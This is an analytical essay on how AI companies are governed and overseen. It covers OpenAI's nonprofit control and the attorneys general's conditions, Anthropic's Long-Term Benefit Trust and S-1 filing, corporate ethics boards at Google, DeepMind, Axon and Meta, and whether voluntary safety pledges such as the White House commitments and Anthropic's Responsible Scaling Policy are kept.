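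Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Their reasoning, reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), is that Altman is still there, while the directors who cared about safety have left, along with leading researchers who shared their concern. Fried and Reiter compare the episode with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the brand in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value amid boycotts and divestment. In 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights.

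The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that a legal power is safe to use. But Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with such guardians, including Anthropic, whose structure has not faced a crisis. Their account of OpenAI also assumes that the directors acted to protect safety. An independent review concluded that the directors dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about AI safety. The two are hard to separate, since directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them can't oversee safety.

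### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they intervened, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would instead keep control of a new public benefit corporation. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns, and the Foundation took a 26% stake.

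Jennings and Bonta agreed in October 2025 not to object. Their main conditions appear in the Delaware announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
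- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.
- The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Members of the Foundation's board make themselves available to Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter.
- The Foundation gives Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to losing its sole right to appoint directors.

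The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary law of public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. What the rule covers depends on what counts as a safety issue. For example, if the company hires fewer testers to launch before a competitor, its directors could call that a budget decision.

Bonta's office can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. But the memorandum only gives the office notice of the largest changes, without the power to veto them. The Foundation's control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board may decide to give those up. The attorney general would then have three weeks to dissuade the directors or find legal grounds to stop them.

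The settlement also requires the company to publish the 2018 Charter, and Delaware's version commits the company to using the Charter's principles in pursuing the mission. If OpenAI ever refused to assist a safer rival, Jennings could cite that commitment, although the Charter's promise to assist leaves the crucial judgements to OpenAI.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But with so many shared directors, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI also has large bills to pay, including a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services that it agreed to buy as part of the deal (Fortune, 2025).

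The attorneys general tried to limit this conflict of interest. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. California requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on whose interests they serve. The company's own chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers.

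The officials were also negotiating with an employer they wanted to keep. The memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic benefit to California, and its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. An attorney general who fears losing a company has a reason not to press it too hard, though that doesn't make the settlement regulatory capture. Fried expects that OpenAI may go back and ask for changes if the structure gets in the way of a stock market listing.

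### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI business, gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later tried, as a donor, to enforce its original mission. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, mainly for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026).

Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors in Oakland deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The law had given him three years to sue. The jury's role was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge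 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict does not clear the company of that accusation. But it shows how hard it is for a donor to challenge a gradual conversion, because there is little harm to point to at first and the deadline to sue may pass before the harm is plain.

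The lawsuit did not change the arrangement for controlling OpenAI that the attorneys general had put in place. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, but most of the people who would use that power are themselves directors of the company.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, so no attorney general supervises its mission as Jennings and Bonta supervise OpenAI's. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation with a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust owns one special-class share, which carries no right to profits but lets five trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

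*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees as of late October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety research.

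The fifth seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. He joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. A trustee who hopes for an executive post has a reason to please the executives, though Cuéllar's move does not show that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee. A mandatory gap between the two roles would weaken that incentive.

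In early October the Trust did not have a working majority on the board because one director had resigned in May and the trustees had not yet filled the seat. That left three directors from the Trust and three elected by shareholders: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have regained their majority at any time by electing someone.

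#### Who can overrule the trustees

Commentators have long disagreed about whether stockholders' apparent power over the Trust is a flaw. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, objected early on that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust under terms that Anthropic had not published, so nobody had shown that it could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried, speaking in June 2026, also understood that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors, but he thought this was an advantage. He expected guardians who know that investors can dismiss them to push the company in their direction without going too far, and so avoid a crisis like OpenAI's. Which view is right depends on whether one worries more that guardians will be reckless or that they will be too timid.

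Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company offered its shares to the public, describes a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company they own together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. It lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The board then moves to staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would need longer to replace it.

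In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the founders' majority has made the override much less useful to outside investors and more useful to insiders. This protects the mission from shareholders who want faster returns, but not from the founders, who work under the commercial pressures that Olah, one of the seven, described in the Vatican.

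#### What the filing tells investors

According to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They exert influence by choosing directors and giving advice. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The directors can dismiss a chief executive who releases such a model, but it would already have been released.

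The filing states that buyers of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, and it has a separate section on the risks of the governance structure. An issuer can face lawsuits over misleading statements in such a document, so the filing's description of the Trust deserves more weight than one in a company blog post.

The Trust is meant to restrain management, but its control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from some of the usual requirements. KSL reports that Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations and governance, which would otherwise consist of independent directors.

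### The charge of ethics washing

Marquis calls the use of the public benefit form by AI companies "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". Combined with what other critics say about OpenAI, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers present their legal structure as a guarantee that they will serve humanity.
2. Their missions are too vague for anyone to prove a breach.
3. The people whom AI may harm cannot sue, and the shareholders who can sue have little reason to.
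4. When the mission has conflicted with money, money has won.
5. Regulators and the public believe in the structure, so they demand less oversight.

If all five are true, the charge holds.

Critics complain that public benefit corporations have vague missions and lack plaintiffs to enforce them, and they are largely correct. A goal such as benefiting humanity can justify either releasing a model or withholding it. Marquis proposes measurable targets with deadlines, public annual reports and independent audits, none of which Delaware law requires. OpenAI's settlement goes somewhat further because it forbids directors to consider profit in safety decisions, a rule they could demonstrably break.

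The main evidence that commercial interests override the nonprofit's mission is from November 2023, when the board tried to impose its will by dismissing Altman and failed within days. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" of it ever imposing its values on the business. The board's failed attempt supports his conclusion better than the lack of evidence he cites. But a board that quietly talked executives out of a risky launch would leave no public trace, and Aprill observes that companies have to disclose so little that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed".

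The claim that these structures reduce demand for oversight has the least evidence behind it. Chris Coons, a US senator for Delaware, welcomed the OpenAI settlement, saying he was "thrilled" that a nonprofit focused on Americans' interests would stay in control (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). The corporate structure reassured him, but nothing in his statement suggests that he would otherwise have been writing a bill.

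OpenAI's history also gives a reason to doubt the whole argument. If its founders had set up an ordinary company in 2015, its directors and shareholders could have reorganised it ten years later without having to convince Jennings or Bonta that they had respected a charitable mission. Because the founders chose a nonprofit, both officials could review the plan for a year, and the company gave up its attempt to end the nonprofit's control. Whatever their motives, the founders gave outsiders a legal means to constrain the company.

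Critics can answer that the attorneys general used this power to preserve an arrangement that had already failed once, and that the arrangement works only if directors act against a company many of them also direct. That is a fair criticism of the settlement, but critics who make it concede that the nonprofit form changed what OpenAI did. Anthropic cannot use the same defense. Its trustees are more separate from the business than most of the Foundation's directors are, but if they neglect the mission, there is no charity for an attorney general to protect.

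### The four oversight questions at both companies

Three groups outside management have some claim to oversee these companies. Less is certain about Anthropic's trustees, because neither the agreement governing the Trust nor a related voting agreement was public when loops examined the structure in early October.

| | OpenAI Foundation's directors | The two attorneys general | Anthropic's trustees |
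|---|---|---|---|
| What can they see? | Whatever the company's board sees, for those who sit on both; the safety committee's chair also gets the board's papers | What OpenAI reports to them, including the material facts behind major changes | Advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model |
| Who chooses and pays them? | The Foundation's board chooses its own members | Voters choose them and taxpayers pay, though the Foundation reimburses California for some reviews | Existing trustees choose new ones; the founders helped select the first |
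| May they publish? | The company must publish a yearly progress report, but directors have no stated right to publish objections | Yes, as both did with the 2025 conditions | They have no known right or duty to publish |
| What must happen if they object? | They can replace the company's directors, and the safety committee can halt a release | A court can settle disputes under California's agreement | They can replace four of the seven directors, unless the founders and employees overrule them |

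The Foundation's directors have the strongest powers, but many of them would have to object to decisions they helped make as company directors. The attorneys general are independent of OpenAI, but they get most of their information from the company and have many other duties in their states.

The companies' answers are weakest on publication. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, ordinarily makes the final decision that a model is safe enough to release. If an OpenAI Foundation director or an Anthropic trustee disagreed with such a decision and failed to change it, neither company would have to tell anyone. Securities law has so far done more to inform outsiders than either company's mission. Anthropic had to set out in a public filing who can outvote whom because it wanted to sell shares, not because its trustees demanded it.

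## Ethics boards and advisory councils

A company's directors can overrule its chief executive, but many work part-time and depend on managers for information. Some companies therefore set up another group to consider the ethics of what they build. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Such a board might review AI models before release, interpret the company's ethical principles or hear from whistleblowers. It might have a veto, or the company might be free to ignore its recommendations.

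### Design choices

An internal board consists of employees, who know whom to ask for information. But senior managers can disband it at will, and members may damage their careers by giving unwelcome advice. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract, which makes its members more independent. However, it depends on public information and whatever the company shares, and the company can send documents late or hide the important part in a long file.

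Appointments and money also affect a board's independence. Schuett and colleagues favour letting a board choose its own later members, because a company that fills the vacancies can gradually change the board's direction. They would also protect members from being removed because of what they decide. A company that funds a board directly can use the money as leverage, so they prefer indirect funding, such as through a trust that receives several years' money in advance.

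A company can agree by contract to follow an external board's decisions. If it then refuses, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. An advisory board can only pressure the company by publishing its advice, resigning, or winning over employees and shareholders. The right to publish therefore matters most to boards with little formal power. Procedure also matters, because a board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency.

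A board can make a company less careful. Engineers who expect the board to catch problems may assess risks less thoroughly themselves, even though a part-time board may only have time for a quick check.

Biddle and colleagues judge an ethics office by how much its abolition would disrupt the company, a test they base on a 1971 theory of power within organisations. Under that theory, an office has power if it copes with uncertainties the organisation faces, nobody else can easily do its job, and other departments' essential work depends on it. A board that must approve every model before release would probably pass the test, but one that meets a few times a year to discuss whatever the company brings to it would not.

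### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help it apply its AI Principles. It had adopted the principles the year before, after an employee rebellion forced it to retreat from a military contract, according to Time's *Google AI ethics council scrapped*. The members included a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a company working on automation in energy and defence, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

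Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from Google's advisory council within a week of its announcement. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, because of her views on LGBTQ people, immigrants and the environment. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The company explained in a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council could not function as Google wanted "in the current environment".

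The council would have met four times in 2019 if Google had not cancelled it. Its agenda was serious and included military uses of AI and the ways AI could help authoritarian states, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019). But the members were unpaid volunteers, and Google's research teams could have ignored their recommendations. Google planned to publish its own summary of the discussions, though it also encouraged members to share general lessons from their work.

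MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University complained that Google had never explained how it chose the council's members, and doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that engineers change constantly. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, objected that the council included only one philosopher. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a board with "authority to say no to projects".

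Better appointments might have saved Google's council, but they would not have given it the authority Gregory wanted. Biddle and colleagues consider the council a good example of a symbolic ethics office, although that judgment is partly a prediction, since Google dissolved the council before it could do its work. Google's employees had no formal role in overseeing the company, yet they had pushed it out of a military contract and then brought down the council in just over a week. Because Google needed their labour, they had leverage that the council's eight volunteers lacked.

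### DeepMind's two boards

Google bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board. The public learned of the board only through a leak. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially, as far as he knew, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google had promised a neutral board.

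Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said in January 2016 that the company's ethics board had convened and was "progressing very well". At that stage, the board's purpose was to educate its members. A year later, DeepMind still refused to say who the members were or what they discussed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the slow start, arguing that a board concerned with long-term issues should do its work well rather than quickly. That is a fair defence of the pace, but it does not explain why the members' names had to be secret.

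According to a report in The Economist's 1843 magazine, relayed by 9to5Google, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale that would give the board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. On paper, the board may have had as much power as any described in this section, but outsiders could not see who its members were.

DeepMind's managers later sought more independence from Google and considered a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended those talks in 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. If the report is accurate, DeepMind's work would instead be reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of executives from Google, the buyer that the board was supposed to restrain.

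A private agreement also depends on its negotiators being willing and able to insist on it. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

DeepMind was much more open about its health business, which worked with British hospitals on an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury and on research into medical scans. When it launched the business in 2016, it announced a panel of independent reviewers. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that DeepMind had chosen people who "could be angry and critical". The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that the nine reviewers had broad access and signed no non-disclosure agreements. They could hire any expert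 at DeepMind's expense, and their only obligation was to publish an annual report.

The reviewers used this freedom to commission a legal opinion on DeepMind's use of patient data from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, and a security audit, which found minor flaws that DeepMind dealt with. They also asked DeepMind to publish its future contracts with public bodies, and it put two new hospital agreements on its website. But the UK's data protection regulator, not the panel, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by handing over patient details. DeepMind was less responsive on a question closer to the interests of its owner, Google. The panel complained two years running that DeepMind had not properly explained its relationship with Google to the public.

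Under new terms the reviewers agreed to in 2018, each would receive £6,157 a year and give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. A DeepMind executive would have the final say on new members. The notice period seems reasonable, because it gave DeepMind time to reply but no power to block publication. The power over appointments was more of a threat to the reviewers' independence, since DeepMind could have used it to keep out the angry critics it said it wanted.

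In June 2018, DeepMind's Dominic King praised the panel of independent reviewers for DeepMind Health as "pioneering oversight" in his reply to its second report (King (2018), *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*). Within months, DeepMind wound the panel down as the health team moved into Google. The reviewers had better access than most ethics boards and could say what they liked, but nothing prevented DeepMind from dissolving the panel.

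### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, best known for the Taser, had an ethics board of about a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. It paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended. Their advice was not binding, but Axon sometimes took it. In 2019 the company decided not to put facial recognition on its body cameras, and it also accepted the board's objection to software that collects data from social media, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law, provided the board's staff.

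In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about a plan to mount Tasers on drones for the police. The board studied it for more than a year and then voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot. The Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways* explains that the majority took Axon's proposed safeguards into account. But they thought it irresponsible to deploy the drone when some police agencies failed to enforce their own policies, an objection Axon could not remove by improving the design.

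Weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop the drones anyway and install them in schools and other possible targets of mass shootings, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. The board had never considered using the drones against mass shooters, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Nine members resigned on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had not, which suggests that they objected to the new plan, or to how Axon announced it, as well as to the drone. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, described the announcement as "jumping over the head of the board" (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*).

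Axon said the same day that it was halting the plan (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The resignations thus seem to have led Axon to halt the plan when the vote had not, but the company was under other pressure too. The digital rights group EFF (2022), one of whose lawyers had sat on the board, thanked the many people who had objected on social media. Axon did not renounce the drone. In a statement that Police Magazine published, its chief executive, Rick Smith, called it "an idea, not a product" and said the company was pausing the programme.

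In January 2023, the former members and the Policing Project published their concerns in full (the Policing Project's *Report on Axon Enterprise's Proposal* (2023) announced the release). By then the former members had no access to the company's plans. Axon had set up a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. By September 2023, Axon had also bought a maker of military drones. The purchase kept the company in the drone business after most of its informed critics had left, though it did not mean that Axon would arm drones with Tasers.

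### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has much stronger protections. It can overrule Meta's decisions about particular posts on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could bind a company. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. In 2023 the board had 22 members and an annual budget of $20 million. One of its committees sets the criteria for choosing cases. Another proposes new members, and the public can suggest candidates. Meta still has some influence because it appoints the trustees.

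The board's binding power is narrow, though. It can make Meta restore a deleted post, but it cannot stop Meta from releasing an AI model or redesigning a product. Having to restore a single post probably does a company little harm, whereas delaying a product may lose it customers and revenue. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a board with binding powers because it would reduce their own. Meta's example suggests that they may accept one if its decisions do not affect the products they sell.

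### Bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike the boards at Google and Axon, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has power over products, because conditions set by the attorneys general let it halt a release. But the chief executive ordinarily approves releases, so if the committee's members are unsure and do nothing, the model is released.

Biddle and colleagues suggest asking whether an ethics office can refuse to approve a project, and whether it ever does. Outsiders can't easily answer the second question about OpenAI, because when a model comes out late, the committee may have intervened or the engineers may have needed more time. Biddle and colleagues also describe an office that has real power but lets products skip review when a deadline is close. Everyone involved may believe the product is safe, but the review fails when commercial pressure is highest.

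At Anthropic the closest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can replace directors but cannot halt a release themselves.

### The case for weak boards

If companies refuse to create strong boards, a weak one may be the only kind available, and Axon's board shows that a weak board can be useful. Its members learned about the drone a year before the public did, so they could explain their objections within days of Axon's announcement, while other critics had to start from a press release. They had also persuaded the company to change course earlier, without a public fight. Biddle and colleagues concede that even an office that only puts up posters about social responsibility might lead a researcher to consider something new.

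A mass resignation is also a credible sign that something is wrong, because members who leave give up their fees, their access and any chance of influencing the next product. Journalists do not need to understand the technology to see that nine of a company's chosen advisers have resigned.

But members can resign only once, and resigning removes the people who were best placed to notice the next problem. They therefore have a reason to stay after losing an argument and try to win the next one. Outsiders can't tell whether the company is taking the advice of members who stay, and may assume it is. Meg Leta Jones, a technology scholar at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that ethics boards provide insight at best and "at worst cover". She would rather see support for a company's opponents, who can criticise it without risking a board seat.

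The signal also depends on the public knowing that the board exists and who is on it. If every member of DeepMind's ethics board had resigned in 2016, the public might never have found out, because DeepMind had not named the members.

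## Public pledges and whether they are kept

A company that wants credit for a pledge has to publish it, whereas DeepMind could keep the members of its ethics board secret for years. Outsiders can compare a published pledge with what the company does. How much they learn depends on how the company words the pledge and what it would lose by changing it.

### The parts of a pledge

An outsider who wants to check a pledge needs to know five things:

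- **Act:** what the company will do or refrain from doing.
- **Trigger:** the circumstances in which the promise applies.
- **Deadline:** the date by which the company will act.
- **Proof:** the evidence that will show whether it acted, and who gets to see that evidence.
- **Revision:** who may change or withdraw the promise, and with how much notice.

Suppose a developer promises to hire an outside laboratory to test whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also promises to publish the report two weeks before release and to give six months' notice before changing this policy. On launch day, a journalist could tell whether the developer had kept these promises.

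A precise promise can be worthless if the conditions under which it applies are badly chosen. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The commitments seven companies made in July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, so a company that released a slightly weaker model had no obligations. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the condition to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

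### Costly signals

Outsiders can also use a pledge to judge whether a company is sincere, if an insincere company would find the pledge too hard to imitate. The economist Michael Spence made the classic version of this argument in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where employers can use a degree to judge a worker's ability because less able workers find degrees harder to earn.

Two hypothetical firms are considering a pledge to delay any model that fails a safety test. Making the pledge would give either firm a reputational gain worth 5. The sincere firm would have delayed such models anyway, so the pledge costs it only 2, in paperwork and lost flexibility. The insincere firm would have released them, so keeping the pledge would cost it 8, mostly in lost sales. The sincere firm comes out 3 ahead if it pledges, while the insincere firm would end up 3 behind, so it does not pledge. Anyone who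 sees a firm make the pledge can therefore infer that it is sincere.

The pledge separates the two firms only while the gain from making it lies between their costs. If public admiration raised the gain to 9, both firms would do so. The pledge also fails to separate them if they might never face the costs, or could withdraw before facing them.

| Conditions | Sincere firm | Insincere firm | Who pledges |
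|---|---|---|---|
| The firm must keep the pledge | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 | Only the sincere firm |
| The trigger has an even chance of occurring, which halves the expected cost | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | Both |
| The firm can withdraw freely before it bears any cost | At least 3 | 5 | Both |

If firms can withdraw a pledge without penalty, the insincere firm enjoys the praise until a model fails the test, then rewrites its policy. Observers who understand this will stop giving credit for such pledges, so the sincere firm loses a way to prove itself. If a firm would lose more than 5 in reputation by withdrawing, the insincere firm would again stay silent. These amounts are much harder to estimate for real companies, but the example suggests that a pledge is informative if keeping it is likely to become expensive and dropping it would be difficult.

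### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. They intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

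Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and says 11 companies scored zero. The detailed results give an average of 23% for the same category, and the entire difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in those results instead of zero.

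Companies tended to satisfy the indicators that required little of them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Fourteen received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, eight of them because they made no models of that kind. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. None of the 16 satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

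A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. For example, a company may guard its model weights well but say little about how, because a detailed description could help a thief. High scores also need caution. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

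The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed, because the study doesn't compare each company's behavior with what it did before signing or with the behavior of similar companies that never signed. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

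Much of the fault lies with the design of the commitments. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring them, and it asked some companies to protect model weights even though most of them did not develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, suit each company's role, and require a public report, for example after six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but they do not treat the page as proof that those actions were sufficient.

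### What companies mean by safety

Many pledges concern "safety", so what they promise depends on what a company counts as safe. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) studies 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected up to July 2025. It uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how language establishes and supports authority.

De and colleagues found that the companies treat safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society. The documents contain much less about accountability, which the researchers define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. When responsibility for preventing a harm is shared, it is unclear who must answer for it afterwards.

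The companies also present safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it therefore releases models gradually and learns from how people use them. Lab testing does have limits, and a developer that claimed to foresee every misuse would be less believable. But this approach makes a promise of safety very hard to break, because the company can treat any harm after release as a lesson for the next version.

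Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", while Google considered self-regulation and co-regulation the most practical approach in the vast majority of cases. Google added that some uses of AI could transform society so much that leaving them to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret this concession as another way for Google to reinforce its authority over everything else. That seems uncharitable. They could just as easily have criticised Google for omitting the concession, so no conduct could refute their interpretation, a weakness it shares with some charges of ethics washing.

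Anthropic compared its evaluations of AI models with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. But a public regulator can close a nuclear plant or ground a plane, whereas a developer that evaluates its own model decides for itself what to do about the result.

De and colleagues analysed texts rather than conduct, and their sample consists of the top search results for each company. Some of the documents they studied are quite specific. Anthropic's safety framework, for example, ties named capabilities to required safeguards. A company that writes down requirements like these gives outsiders something to check its conduct against, at least until it revises them.

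### Promises that companies revised

Anthropic published the first version of this framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment applied to training more powerful models as well as releasing them, according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

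This promise was far more demanding than anything in the White House commitments. It specified an action and the condition that would trigger it, and Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping the promise. But Anthropic judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, and it could amend the policy.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the promise to pause. The company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later argued that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came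 to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The reversal is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. If competition raised the sincere firm's cost in the example from 2 to 6, even that firm would lose by keeping its pledge. However, Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have stopped giving any weight to developers' safety promises. Nobody can now hold Anthropic to the pause, whether it broke a promise or amended a policy.

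When it announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency and accountability in its decisions. The policy (Anthropic, 2026) has sections on risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals and outside review, including how the company selects reviewers and what access they get. Anthropic gave up a promise about its conduct and made further promises about what it would disclose. Outsiders may learn more about the risks than before, but have less ground for insisting that the company stop.

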